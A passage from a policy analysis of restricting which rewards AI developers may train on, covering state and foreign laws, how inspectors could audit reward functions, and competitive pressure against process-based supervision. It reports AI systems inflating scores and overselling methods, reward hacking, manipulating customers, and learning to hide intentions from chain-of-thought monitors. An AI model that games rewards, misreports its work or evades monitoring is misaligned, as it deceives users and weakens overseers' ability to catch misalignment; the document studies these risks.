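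Results are more favourable for ordinary office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that those newer models still fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

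The gap may close quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Drafters should therefore treat estimates of how much uncheckable work a restriction would sacrifice as uncertain and likely to become outdated.

### A possible cost to safety research

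Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argue that models which perform well only where someone can check them will do poor safety research. The models' reports will look convincing, but the experiments may not answer the question and the conclusions may be wrong. A laboratory that relied on this work could believe it had made a system safe when it hadn't. The same models could speed up the research that makes AI more capable, much of which has numerical targets. Restricting training to checkable tasks could widen this gap between safety and capability research, and so make AI less safe.

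The time needed for checking makes the problem worse. Suppose a model produces 50 safety findings a month, of which ten are sound, and a researcher needs two days to check each one. The laboratory spends 100 days of work to obtain ten sound findings, or ten days for each. If a researcher could produce a sound finding alone in eight days, using the model would slow the laboratory down.

In Owen and Bye's study, both models inflated their scores and oversold their methods, which supports the worry about convincing reports. Kirgis and colleagues' results are less alarming, because their agents didn't misrepresent their final results and dropped attractive claims that failed, so a reader could see that the work was weak. Some safety research also has a usable score. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents did better than a human comparison at training a strong model under a weaker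 model's supervision, which is one way to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Rewards for revenue and engagement would do little to teach a model safety research, so banning only those rewards would do little to hinder that training. A rule that also excluded expert approval, rubrics and debate would hinder it. A drafter persuaded by Redwood's argument could permit those methods for safety research and require experts to redo the work behind a random sample of approved findings from scratch, to find out how many are correct.

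## Writing the restriction into rules and checking compliance

A restriction on rewards needs a rule that binds developers, and outsiders must be able to check that developers follow it. The rule could be a company's published commitment, a law about how products behave, or a law about what developers may reward in training. Governments have so far preferred laws about products. Several of these deal with flattery, dependence or engagement, but a developer could obey most of them and still train a model to maximise the time people spend with it.

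### Three forms of rule

For the web shop's agent, the three forms might read as follows:

A developer could make the commitment, "We do not use customers' purchases to train our agents or to choose between versions of them." A law on product behaviour might read, "A shop's agent must not press a customer who has declined an offer." A law on the training objective might read, "A developer must not use customers' purchases to train an agent or to choose between versions of it."

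An official can check compliance with the law on product behaviour by posing as a customer, declining an offer and seeing how the product responds. But the developer can comply without changing the reward, for example by blocking pushy replies before customers see them. Blocking them may only change the form of the pressure. When Williams and colleagues filtered recognisable lies out of their training data, the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead.

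The commitment and the law on training both apply to the reward itself, so checking compliance with either requires access to the developer's records. A company can adopt a commitment in a week and word it in its engineers' own terms, but it can also withdraw the commitment and decide what outsiders may see. A law can give officials the power to demand records, but its definitions have to last for years while training methods change every few months.

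| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it regulates | Does it reach the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | In force | Disclosure and responses to self-harm | No |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed; main duties start in July 2027 | How chatbots treat children | Partly, by limiting the use of children's data |
| California's AB 1709 | Signed; starts on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it | Personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s | No, but the reward may be evidence of intent |
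| China's measures on human-like AI | In force since July 2026 | Emotional dependence and excessive use | Apparently only through rules on users' data |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | In force since February 2025 | Harmful manipulation | No, but the reward may be evidence of an objective |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed in Congress | Very capable or dangerous systems | No |

### California's chatbot laws

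California's SB 243, adopted in October 2025, sets rules for operators of companion chatbots but contains nothing about training (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). It covers systems that give human-like answers and can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for conversations about suicide. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

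Earlier drafts of the law included a duty to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, according to a California Senate committee analysis. These rewards were for users and were unrelated to the scores used in reinforcement learning. The bill still contained this duty, along with regular third-party audits, when a California Assembly committee considered it, but the enacted law has neither. The duty would still have let a developer train on return visits, provided the finished chatbot didn't urge anyone to return.

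California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", named after a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) replaces SB 243's duties towards minors with a much longer list. Operators that allow child users must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering a child excessively, discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often. By default, a child can chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. OpenAI supported the law, according to CalMatters.

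A chatbot rewarded for engagement is likely to learn several of the behaviours on that list. A developer that kept such a reward would have to train against those behaviours or filter them out. This gives the developer a reason to drop the reward but does not require it to.

SB 1119 comes closest to regulating the reward in its rules on data. An operator may use a child's personal information from the chatbot only for a few purposes, such as providing or maintaining a service the child requested, protecting safety and obeying the law. Fitting a reward model to a 15-year-old's reactions arguably goes beyond those purposes. An operator would probably reply that improving a chatbot is part of maintaining it, and a court would have to decide. The rules also don't cover adults' data, so a developer could train on adults' reactions and offer the resulting model to children.

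None of this applies to the web shop, because California's definition of a companion chatbot excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service. Neither law would cover an agent that learned to pressure customers into buying.

### The ban on personalised feeds

AB 1709 forbids large parts of the social-media business model for users under 16. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026), a platform may offer these users accounts only without "addictive features", which include autoplay and feeds that choose posts using information about the user. The penalty is up to $50,000 per affected minor for a knowing violation and $25,000 for a negligent one.

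A platform could comply by turning off personalised ranking for younger users and still train its ranking system on everyone else's engagement. The definition of a feed covers media that users generate or share, so it excludes a chatbot's replies. However, the state's attorney general can add other features by regulation.

The statute does mention purpose, describing addictive features as "intended to maximize engagement" and likely to lead to compulsive use. If a prosecutor had to prove that intention, the reward code would help, because rewarding a model for minutes watched shows a fairly clear purpose. The objective would then be evidence against a feature, but training on it would remain lawful.

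Google and YouTube, Meta, and TikTok each sued on 4 November 2026 to challenge California's limits on feeds and autoplay for under-16s. The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026) reports that all three cases rely on the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and on Section 230, a federal law that limits platforms' liability for other people's posts. Google emphasises parents' choices. Meta emphasises its editorial discretion, comparing how it arranges posts to how a newspaper decides which stories to print. TikTok argues that it would have to redesign its service for younger users. Rijo's *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban* (2026) notes that in August a federal judge rejected a similar First Amendment challenge to the state's earlier law on feeds.

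A law on rewards would probably face the same constitutional challenge. A developer could argue that choosing what to reward is part of choosing what its chatbot will say. The state could answer that the developer remains free to publish any reply it likes and has lost only one source of training data. Such a law seems easier to defend than a ban on a feed, but a court that regarded personalised ranking as speech might extend the protection to the training behind it. The Section 230 argument looks weaker for chatbots, because their replies come from the operator's own model rather than from another user.

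A settlement can avoid some of these difficulties because the company agrees to its terms. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle the states' claims that it had harmed teenagers. CalMatters reports that Meta will also limit "likes" on minors' accounts and stop sending notifications during school hours. Both measures again change the product, but a future settlement could specify which signals a company may train on and who may inspect the records.

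### China, the European Union and Congress

Five government departments issued China's rules in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa. Xinhua (2026) reports that platforms must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises, limit excessive use and give users full control of their personal data.

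Most of these duties concern the running service. Users' control over their data could affect training, since a user who withdraws a conversation may prevent the platform from training on it later. But the platform could still use other users' data to reward a model for long conversations.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also prohibits systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty to similar effect. The manipulation clause applies where distortion is either the objective or the effect, so a regulator doesn't have to prove what the developer intended. The prohibition applies when a company sells, deploys or uses the system. A developer could therefore lawfully train a model with revenue as the reward, and would break Article 5 only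 if the resulting product manipulated people in ways likely to cause significant harm.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much broader and covers training in less detail. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Their summary also covers systems that a developer could easily modify to meet the first standard. The bill would pause advanced development until a new federal regulator had set rules. According to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, the traits listed in the bill include dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

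A definition based on a model's abilities applies regardless of how the model acquired them. A system trained only on proofs and unit tests would be illegal if it became capable enough, while a mediocre AI sales agent could train on revenue indefinitely. Supporters of the strictest version of the restriction might welcome a ban on the first system, but the definition doesn't help a drafter who is concerned about the kind of goal that training produces.

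Lawmakers would have almost no models for a law on the training objective. The proposal by Cohen and colleagues to ban capable long-term planners is a partial one, since it mentions how developers train such agents, but it too would need a definition that an inspector could apply to a particular reward.

### Objections from the critics

Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, wants the courts to block California's feed law, which he calls "deeply flawed on many levels" (Calvert, 2026, *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the governor to veto the law. It argued that the definition of addictive features is so broad that the law would in effect ban social media for children under 16 and cut them off from essential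 information.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, objects to chatbot laws in more detail. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that legislators are copying measures that already failed for social media. The essay advises against age checks for all users, time limits, content restrictions and laws based on claims of "addiction". It also warns against scapegoating sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Ambrose accepts that suicides and other recent cases show a need for regulation, but prefers parental controls, disclosure of paid content and specific rules for conversations about suicide.

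Several of these objections don't apply to a rule on rewards. Such a rule doesn't require anyone to prove their age, and it doesn't forbid any topic or limit how long a person may chat. It would also protect adults, whom most of the new laws leave out.

But Ambrose's warning about a patchwork of state laws applies more strongly to rules on rewards than to rules on chatbots. Ambrose counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills. An operator can show a different interface to users in California, but it can't cheaply train a separate large model for each state. The strictest state's rule on rewards would therefore tend to become the national rule. People who want a restriction may see that as an advantage, though it strengthens the argument that Congress should decide.

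Congress could also remove the states' power to act. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished federal draft that circulated in October. A LinkedIn post tied the draft to Anthropic, but the document names no author or sponsor. The draft would stop states from making their own rules about how AI developers disclose safety plans, report incidents or have their models evaluated, but states could still enforce laws on children, privacy and consumer protection. Under it, a state would have a better chance of keeping a ban on engagement rewards if it wrote the ban as a consumer protection law.

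### Regulating how long an agent works alone

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM, proposes regulating how agents operate instead of how they are trained, by limiting how many actions an agent may take without a person's involvement. Osogami argues that single actions are usually harmless because developers can recognise and exclude the harmful ones, but that nobody can be sure a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised actions is harmless.

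The limit could rise gradually. In the simplest version, if experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, agents may take T actions. The regulator would then wait for evidence about T before raising the limit again. Osogami points out that an inspector can count actions directly, whereas a rule about an agent's effects would require observing the state of the world around it.

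Suppose the shop's agents have completed 10,000 sequences of 100 actions without a serious incident. A standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible risk, at 95% confidence, at 3 divided by the number of trials, or 0.03% per sequence. If shops ran a million such sequences a year, up to 300 serious incidents would still be consistent with that record. The calculation assumes that future sequences resemble past ones but, as Osogami acknowledges, an agent might behave harmlessly until a date when its developer will already have deployed it.

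A regulator would also have to define what counts as one action. If an agent writes a script of a hundred commands and runs it once, that could count as one action or a hundred.

Osogami's rule applies however a developer trained the agent, so it doesn't restrict which rewards the developer uses. A shop agent trained on quarterly revenue could operate legally if it reported to the owner every 50 actions, while an agent trained only on unit tests would break the limit if it took 5,000 actions on a repair without reporting. The two rules could work together, since if the restriction on rewards failed to prevent a bad goal, the limit on unsupervised work would reduce what the agent could do to pursue it.

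### Why computing power doesn't reveal the reward

Existing laws often cover models based on the amount of computation used to train them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities. California's SB 53, a transparency law for the largest developers, uses a threshold of 10²⁶. The federal draft that Rijo describes would use 10²⁵ and expressly count later reinforcement learning.

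Regulators like these thresholds because they can estimate the total without reading any code. Osogami gives the usual formula for a language model,

C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵. An inspector could check such a figure against the number of chips a company owns and how long they ran.

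The formula doesn't include what the training rewarded. If the shop's developer scores a million attempts with unit tests and another million of the same length by whether the customer bought something, the two runs use about the same amount of computation.

The prohibited part of a training run may also be tiny. If a developer fine-tuned the Llama model on a billion tokens from conversations that ended in a sale, this would add one part in 15,000 to the original training compute. Reinforcement learning would use more compute per token because the model has to generate its own attempts, but even ten times as much would add less than 0.1%.

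Osogami objects on different grounds that much of an agent's ability now comes from computation during use. Counting that computation isn't a good substitute either, because several copies of an agent may work on the same problem in parallel, one run may reuse another's stored results, and an agent that keeps learning has no clear boundary between training and use.

Compute thresholds are still useful for deciding which companies to inspect. Measuring compute can also show whether a company has disclosed all its training. If the runs it lists account for only 80% of the computation its training machines performed, an inspector should ask about the rest.

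### Broken promises and the Federal Trade Commission

A published commitment might be legally enforceable even without a new law, because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy on deception, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions.

The FTC is already examining AI companies under this power. Fortune (2025) reported an inquiry into the risks to children who use chatbots as companions. CBS News reported that the agency had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Axios then reported that it also wanted testimony from Anthropic executives (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify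 in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). A subpoena doesn't mean a company has done anything wrong, and the reported subjects don't obviously include rewards. But the inquiries suggest that the agency is willing to compare what AI companies say about safety with what they do.

Suppose the shop agent's developer publishes the commitment given earlier, then fine-tunes the agent on chats that ended in a purchase. The published statement would be false. It would also be material if it was likely to affect customers' choices. Some customers might well avoid an agent that had learned from past sales to pressure them, so the FTC would have a reasonable case.

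A looser promise would be harder to enforce. "We do not use reinforcement learning on purchases" might be literally true of the same developer, because lawyers could describe its method as supervised fine-tuning. The FTC can act against a true statement that misleads, but it would have to show how ordinary customers understood it. Statements of belief or intention, such as Anthropic's 2023 remarks on process-based training, would be even harder to enforce.

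OpenAI's 2025 post about what it optimises ChatGPT for is also a poor basis for a case about return visits, because OpenAI disclosed in the post that it tracks those visits.

One possible remedy is to make the developer delete the model. In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the models it had developed with users' photos. A similar order against a developer that had broken a promise about rewards would remove the benefit of breaking it, though a court might hesitate to make a developer destroy a model that had cost billions.

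Enforcement of this kind also gives cautious companies a reason to promise nothing. Lawmakers could respond by requiring every large developer to publish a description of its rewards, and the FTC could then pursue developers whose descriptions were false. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a related framework from the group Americans for Responsible Innovation. That framework concerns the use of AI in developing new models, and a drafter could add a question about what the new models earn rewards for.

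### What an inspector would examine

Suppose the shop agent's developer has 200 reward functions, the pieces of code that score each attempt. The rule forbids the developer from using customers' behaviour to train the agent or to choose between versions.

The inspector first reads the reward code to find every input to each score. A function that runs ten discount codes and counts the correct results is easy to approve. Another function might load a file called "quality model" and return the model's output. The inspector can't tell from the code whether that model was trained on engineers' judgements or on sales.

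To find out, the inspector needs the data lineage, which is a record of where each dataset came from and how the developer changed it. Here the lineage runs from the quality model to a table of past chats, and then to a column that records whether the customer paid. If the lineage ends at a file that nobody can explain, the developer should have to replace the model or prove where the data came from, because otherwise poor record-keeping would be the easiest way to pass.

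An inspector can check whether a supposedly closed environment contacted anything outside it by comparing the network log of each connection made during training with a list of permitted addresses. Such a log could have exposed the misconfigured access token in *K2-Horizon*, because it would have included the agents' requests to private repositories. The inspector still needs the lineage records, because network logs can't show customer data that someone copied into the sandbox beforehand.

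Inspectors can easily overlook records of how the developer chose between saved versions of the model. Suppose that on five occasions the developer had eight candidates and each time released the one with the highest sales in a trial. If sales neither influenced the choice nor correlated with the candidates' other merits, this would happen about once in 33,000 times (8⁵ = 32,768). The pattern gives the inspector a reason to ask for the rejected candidates' test scores and the messages in which staff discussed the decisions, though it doesn't prove that the developer chose on sales, since better code may also sell more.

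Interviews can uncover signals that nobody recorded as rewards. The inspector should ask engineers and product managers separately which numbers they looked at before the last release. If the engineers mention unit tests and the product managers mention monthly revenue, the written selection policy is probably incomplete. Staff will answer more freely if the law protects them from retaliation.

SB 1119 gives some idea of what access a legislature will grant. Its auditors may see all documentation reasonably necessary for their work, and operators must keep it while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterward. But an operator can require auditors to read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The attorney general can obtain the full audit report only for cause, and the operator may redact trade secrets from it. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue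 are exempt until 2032.

The law requires an audit every two years, which would be far too infrequent for some training methods. Cursor's live training cycle takes about five hours, so a company that ran such cycles continuously could produce about 3,500 versions between audits. An inspector would need an automatic record of every update, which the developer couldn't alter afterwards.

### How many reward functions to read

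An inspector with limited time may want to read a random sample. If k of the developer's N reward functions break the rule and the inspector reads n of them, the chance of including at least one violation is

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose that 2 of the 200 functions use production data, meaning records from the live shop. With a sample of 20, the formula becomes

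P = 1 − (180 × 179) / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.19.

The inspector would miss both violations about four times in five. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one, the inspector would have to sample 137 functions, more than two-thirds of the total.

Small samples are better at catching widespread violations. If ten functions broke the rule, a sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 66% of the time. The size of the company matters less than one might expect. A laboratory with 2,000 reward functions and the same 1% rate of violations would need a sample of about 220 for a 90% chance of including at least one of the 20 that broke the rule.

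These figures assume that the inspector recognises every violation on sight. The quality model shows why that is optimistic. If an inspector recognises a violation only 70% of the time, reading 137 of the 200 functions has a 73% chance of finding at least one of the two violations, down from 90%. Reading all 200 would raise this to 91%, but at two hours per function it would take 400 hours, or ten weeks for one person.

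A better plan is to search all 200 reward functions automatically for links to production databases and for models of unknown origin, read everything the search flags, and sample from the rest. One violation may justify a full inspection. The inspector should also compare the developer's list with its training jobs before sampling, because a developer that wanted to hide two reward functions could leave them off the list.

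### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is a useful precedent for letting outsiders see a laboratory's internal evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI's help with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

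That disagreement is a good argument for inside access. Someone who could read only the company's own report would have had a less accurate picture, and METR was able to correct that picture in public.

The assessment also shows that the public may learn little from such access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. The assessment is not a precedent for checking rewards, because METR was studying the speed of research. A company that grants access voluntarily can also refuse it next time.

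Developers would have similar reasons to keep their rewards secret, because training environments are expensive and competitors would like to copy them. The restriction also needs some secrecy to work, since a hidden unit test stops being a good check once its answers appear in the next model's training data.

A law could let the inspector see more than the public. The inspector would have access to every reward function and its data, and the government would receive an unredacted report. The public version could list the number of reward functions, how many the inspector read, how many had a complete data trail and how many broke the rule. For the shop's developer, it might show that the inspector read 137 of 200, traced the data for 131 of those and found one that used customers' purchases. Customers would learn that the developer had broken its promise and that six other reward functions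 had data the inspector couldn't fully trace, while competitors would learn nothing that could help them build anything.

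## Keeping the restriction when competitors do not

An inspector can confirm that a developer has kept to the restriction so far, but the developer may still drop it once a rival that trains on customers' purchases starts to take its business. In the closest precedent, some safety researchers and at least one laboratory said in 2022 and 2023 that they preferred process-based supervision, but the industry trained on results anyway.

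### How process-based supervision lost ground

For a while, process-based supervision seemed able to compete. DeepMind's *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that rewarding a model for correct final answers reduced its wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Errors in the model's working increased slightly, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

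OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) then reported that judging steps worked clearly better than judging final answers. Hunter Lightman and colleagues trained two reward models to grade mathematical solutions, one with feedback on final answers and the other with feedback on each step. A language model wrote many solutions to each problem in a standard test set, and each reward model picked the one it ranked highest. The reward model trained on steps picked correct solutions more often, and its lead grew with the number of solutions per problem.

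An example with invented numbers illustrates why the lead might grow. Suppose the outcome-trained grader has a 2% chance of accepting a wrong solution and the other grader has a 0.2% chance. Given ten wrong solutions, the outcome-trained grader will accept at least one 18% of the time, and the other will 2% of the time. Given a hundred, the figures are 87% and 18%.

Safer methods sometimes reduce performance, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. OpenAI described its result as a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, and hoped this would encourage developers to adopt process supervision, but said nobody knew how far the finding would generalise. The experiment also compared two ways of choosing between finished solutions, rather than two models trained by reinforcement learning.

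OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and models trained on the correctness of their final answers soon became the standard for difficult reasoning. In July 2025, a participant in the online discussion of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* wrote that advocating process-based training no longer made much sense because such training was uncompetitive. The participant added that outcome training had not yet produced the opaque reasoning that some people had feared. It had produced plenty of reward hacking, but the models' written reasoning usually revealed it.

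Safety researchers began to base safety arguments on that readable reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes that, before release, a developer show that its model lacks dangerous abilities when it can't reason in writing, and that a monitor can detect any dangerous abilities that written reasoning makes possible. A developer could make this argument about a model trained entirely on outcomes.

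IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes a theoretical result suggesting that any performance gap between process and outcome supervision probably comes from the algorithms in use, not from an inherent statistical difficulty. A better algorithm could therefore put process supervision, the safer method, ahead again. Its supporters could briefly hope in 2023 that it would stay ahead, but a drafter shouldn't rely on that.

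### Whether the industry crossed a line

The participant in the 2025 discussion concluded that developers face strong pressure to break a safety rule if breaking it makes models more capable or poses no serious, immediate danger. The participant thought developers would probably also break a rule against training on a model's private reasoning as soon as doing so became useful enough.

Rohin Shah replied that there had never been a line to cross, except perhaps at Anthropic. Shah remembered five to ten people, out of thousands of employees at Google DeepMind, who favoured process-based training for safety reasons. At OpenAI, many people had preferred outcome rewards on safety grounds, because they didn't want training to put pressure on a model's reasoning. Shah saw some signs that developers would keep using outcome rewards even for long, fuzzy tasks, but considered the question open, since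 reasoning models had existed for only about a year.

Another participant remembered this the same way as Shah. They also thought people should defend a line even if they expect to lose it, because a slow retreat is better than a fast one, unless defending it gets in the way of a better strategy.

If Shah is right, the industry had made no promise to break, so drafters can't use the episode to judge how well a promise would have held. It does suggest that developers will abandon a preferred method when the alternative produces much better models. Safety researchers also disagreed about which method was safer, so a company under commercial pressure could choose outcome rewards and cite respectable safety reasons.

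The newer norm against training on private reasoning has had a better start. People at competing companies endorsed the paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, including Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, later published a brief with the same title. In a talk published by FAR.AI, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, one of the paper's lead authors was pleased that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss the subject in the documents they publish with new models.

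But the norm only requires developers to weigh the cost. One participant in the 2025 discussion said the paper created common knowledge but committed no one to anything. The same person described how a company might abandon the norm. Models will sometimes write down bad intentions and then act on them. If the company penalises the written intentions during training, it will see less bad behaviour in its products, so it will face commercial and public pressure to use the penalty, even though this may teach models to hide their intentions.

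OpenAI has since broken the norm by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's account of training runs in which some graders could see the models' reasoning. OpenAI argued that this access had no easily measured effect on the graders' rewards, and that its measure of how well people can monitor the reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research thought the direct danger from the model was little changed. It worried more that researchers might have lost evidence of misalignment, and that the problem could spread to later models trained partly on the model's outputs.

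OpenAI treated the episode as a mistake that needed explaining, which is some evidence that the company takes the norm seriously. But the accident gave OpenAI no obvious commercial advantage. A restriction on customer rewards would be harder to keep, because a company that broke it might sell more.

### Two states that maintain themselves

Ought's 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* called outcome-based optimisation an attractor, meaning that systems tend to drift towards training on results and then stay there.

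Suppose the web shop's developer divides its agent into three parts, one to find a fault, one to repair it and one to explain the repair to the owner. An engineer judges each part separately. The developer then notices that sales rise a little if it trains all three together on sales, so it does. The part that finds faults may now write notes that help the repairing part but that the engineer can't understand. If that happens, the engineer can no longer judge the notes, the developer has to rely on sales to tell whether the agent works, and it becomes difficult to go back to training the parts separately.

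Ought thought that process supervision might also maintain itself. In a sufficiently advanced process-based system, one part would propose changes and give reasons, and another would check the proposals. If the first part proposed adjusting some weights only because this raised sales, the second would reject the change because it made the system harder to understand.

This protection is weaker. Ought acknowledged that it works only within a single system, and only if there is a fairly clear difference between parts that have an understandable job of their own and parts that don't. It can't stop a competitor from building a different system and taking customers.

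The essay was cautious about whether process-based or outcome-based systems would win. In 2022 most of the world's software still consisted of understandable steps with little machine learning, so process-based systems were ahead. But researchers in computer vision and language had also started with structured systems, and had replaced them with systems trained end to end. Ought observed that DeepMind and OpenAI had better tools for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on steps, and that their researchers preferred outcome-based methods even where those worked worse. It expected companies to switch to process supervision for the most important uses if early advanced systems caused trouble, provided someone had already made the method good enough.

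Ivan Vendrov suggested that process-based systems could outcompete outcome-based ones by being cheaper. The maker of a robotic arm could train one network to turn camera images directly into movements, or connect a general vision network to a general movement network. Many manufacturers could share the cost of the general networks, so the second design might be much cheaper. Vendrov was unsure whether a shared model that each buyer fine-tunes would be as safe as a process-based system or only as safe as an outcome-based one. Lambert and Timbers found that by 2026 developers were merging their specialist models into one, which moves away from the modular design Vendrov described.

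A restriction to closed tasks protects less than Ought wanted, because a developer could still train the web shop's three parts together on unit tests. But it also puts a developer that keeps the restriction at less of a disadvantage to its rivals.

### Nuclear weapons, open borders and one defector

In 2023, Michael Cohen, who later proposed the ban on capable long-term planners, argued with Paul Christiano over how much governments could do about a rival that refuses to take part. LessWrong collects Cohen's side of the exchange in *All of michaelcohen's Comments + Replies*.

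Cohen and Christiano agreed that the safest route to very capable AI was to have language models reason in writing and divide hard tasks into understandable pieces. Cohen wanted to stop there and avoid long-horizon reinforcement learning. Christiano thought such systems probably wouldn't be competitive enough. He wanted developers to train the improved performance from this process back into the model, using an overseer's judgement of each action as the reward. He guessed that this would reduce the chance of a fatal competitive disadvantage by about 30% compared with training the model only to imitate. He thought there was still a good chance that the model couldn't compete, in which case developers would need new techniques or careful training on outcomes.

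Cohen replied that countries often turn down enormous economic gains. Rich countries could become much richer by opening their borders and allowing more housing, but they don't, even though no treaty stops them. Very few countries have nuclear weapons, although a weapon would seem to give any country an advantage. Cohen also doubted that a government would risk a conflict between great powers to grow faster if its economy was already growing by 25% a year thanks to AI that only imitated people.

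The United States, the European Union and China could put heavy pressure on everyone else, and the permitted AI systems could help them find illegal projects. Cohen added that a country has reason to ban a dangerous project even if its rivals allow theirs. Suppose two countries each run a project with a 1% chance of killing everyone. If one country stops, the total risk falls from about 2% to 1%, and its own citizens benefit as much as anyone.

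Christiano was also optimistic about coordination. He agreed with Cohen if Cohen meant that limiting AI would not be much harder than limiting nuclear weapons. But he thought it fair to call that "strong global coordination", and said governments would have to do somewhat better than they had with nuclear weapons.

Another participant, Matthew Barnett, argued that the agreement would fall apart if even one country defected successfully. Economic models predict that open borders would roughly double world output once, over several decades, whereas Barnett thought advanced AI would probably multiply it by between ten and ten thousand within a single decade. A small country that allowed advanced AI could become the world's leading economic power within ten years.

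Barnett's range works out at between 26% and 151% growth a year. The 25% that Cohen imagined under a ban is already close to the bottom of it. The disagreement therefore depends on how much of the growth requires the forbidden methods. If a defector is growing at rate d and the rest of the world at rate c, the defector's economy matches all the others combined after

T = ln R / ln[(1 + d) / (1 + c)]

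years, where R is the size of the other economies relative to the defector's at the start. For a country with 1% of the world economy, R is 99. If it grows by 151% a year while the others grow by 25%, it catches up in less than seven years. If the forbidden methods add only ten percentage points, so that it grows by 35%, it needs about 60 years, and the others have time to respond.

Cohen and Barnett discussed a ban on advanced reinforcement learning in general. A country that restricted outcome rewards to closed tasks would keep its training on code, mathematics and simulations, so a defector would gain only what open-world rewards add. The gains in the live tests described earlier were a few percent on narrow product measures. Nobody can convert those figures into national growth rates, but they are far from the advantage Barnett had in mind.

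This follows Christiano's view, from the same discussion, that the main purpose of technical safety work is to make the policy request less demanding. A good technique reduces what people have to give up and makes the agreement more stable. It also lets countries keep more powerful AI, which they can use to enforce the agreement or show why they need it. Without such compromises, he said, the sensible request would be to pause AI development until people understood safety better. By this standard, a restriction to closed tasks is worth having if it removes much of the danger while requiring people to give up only a small part of what a pause would. Christiano also said he would quickly change his mind about process-based training if it made hidden misalignment more likely at a given level of ability. The o3 results are a reason to apply the same test to closed tasks.

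### Promises and proposals in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The organisers of a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). Anthropic had presented itself as unusually cautious, so a drafter should hesitate to rely on similar promises from other developers. But the decision is weaker evidence about a promise to restrict outcome-based reinforcement learning, because a pause could make a company lose its place among the leading developers, and giving up one source of reward is a much smaller sacrifice.

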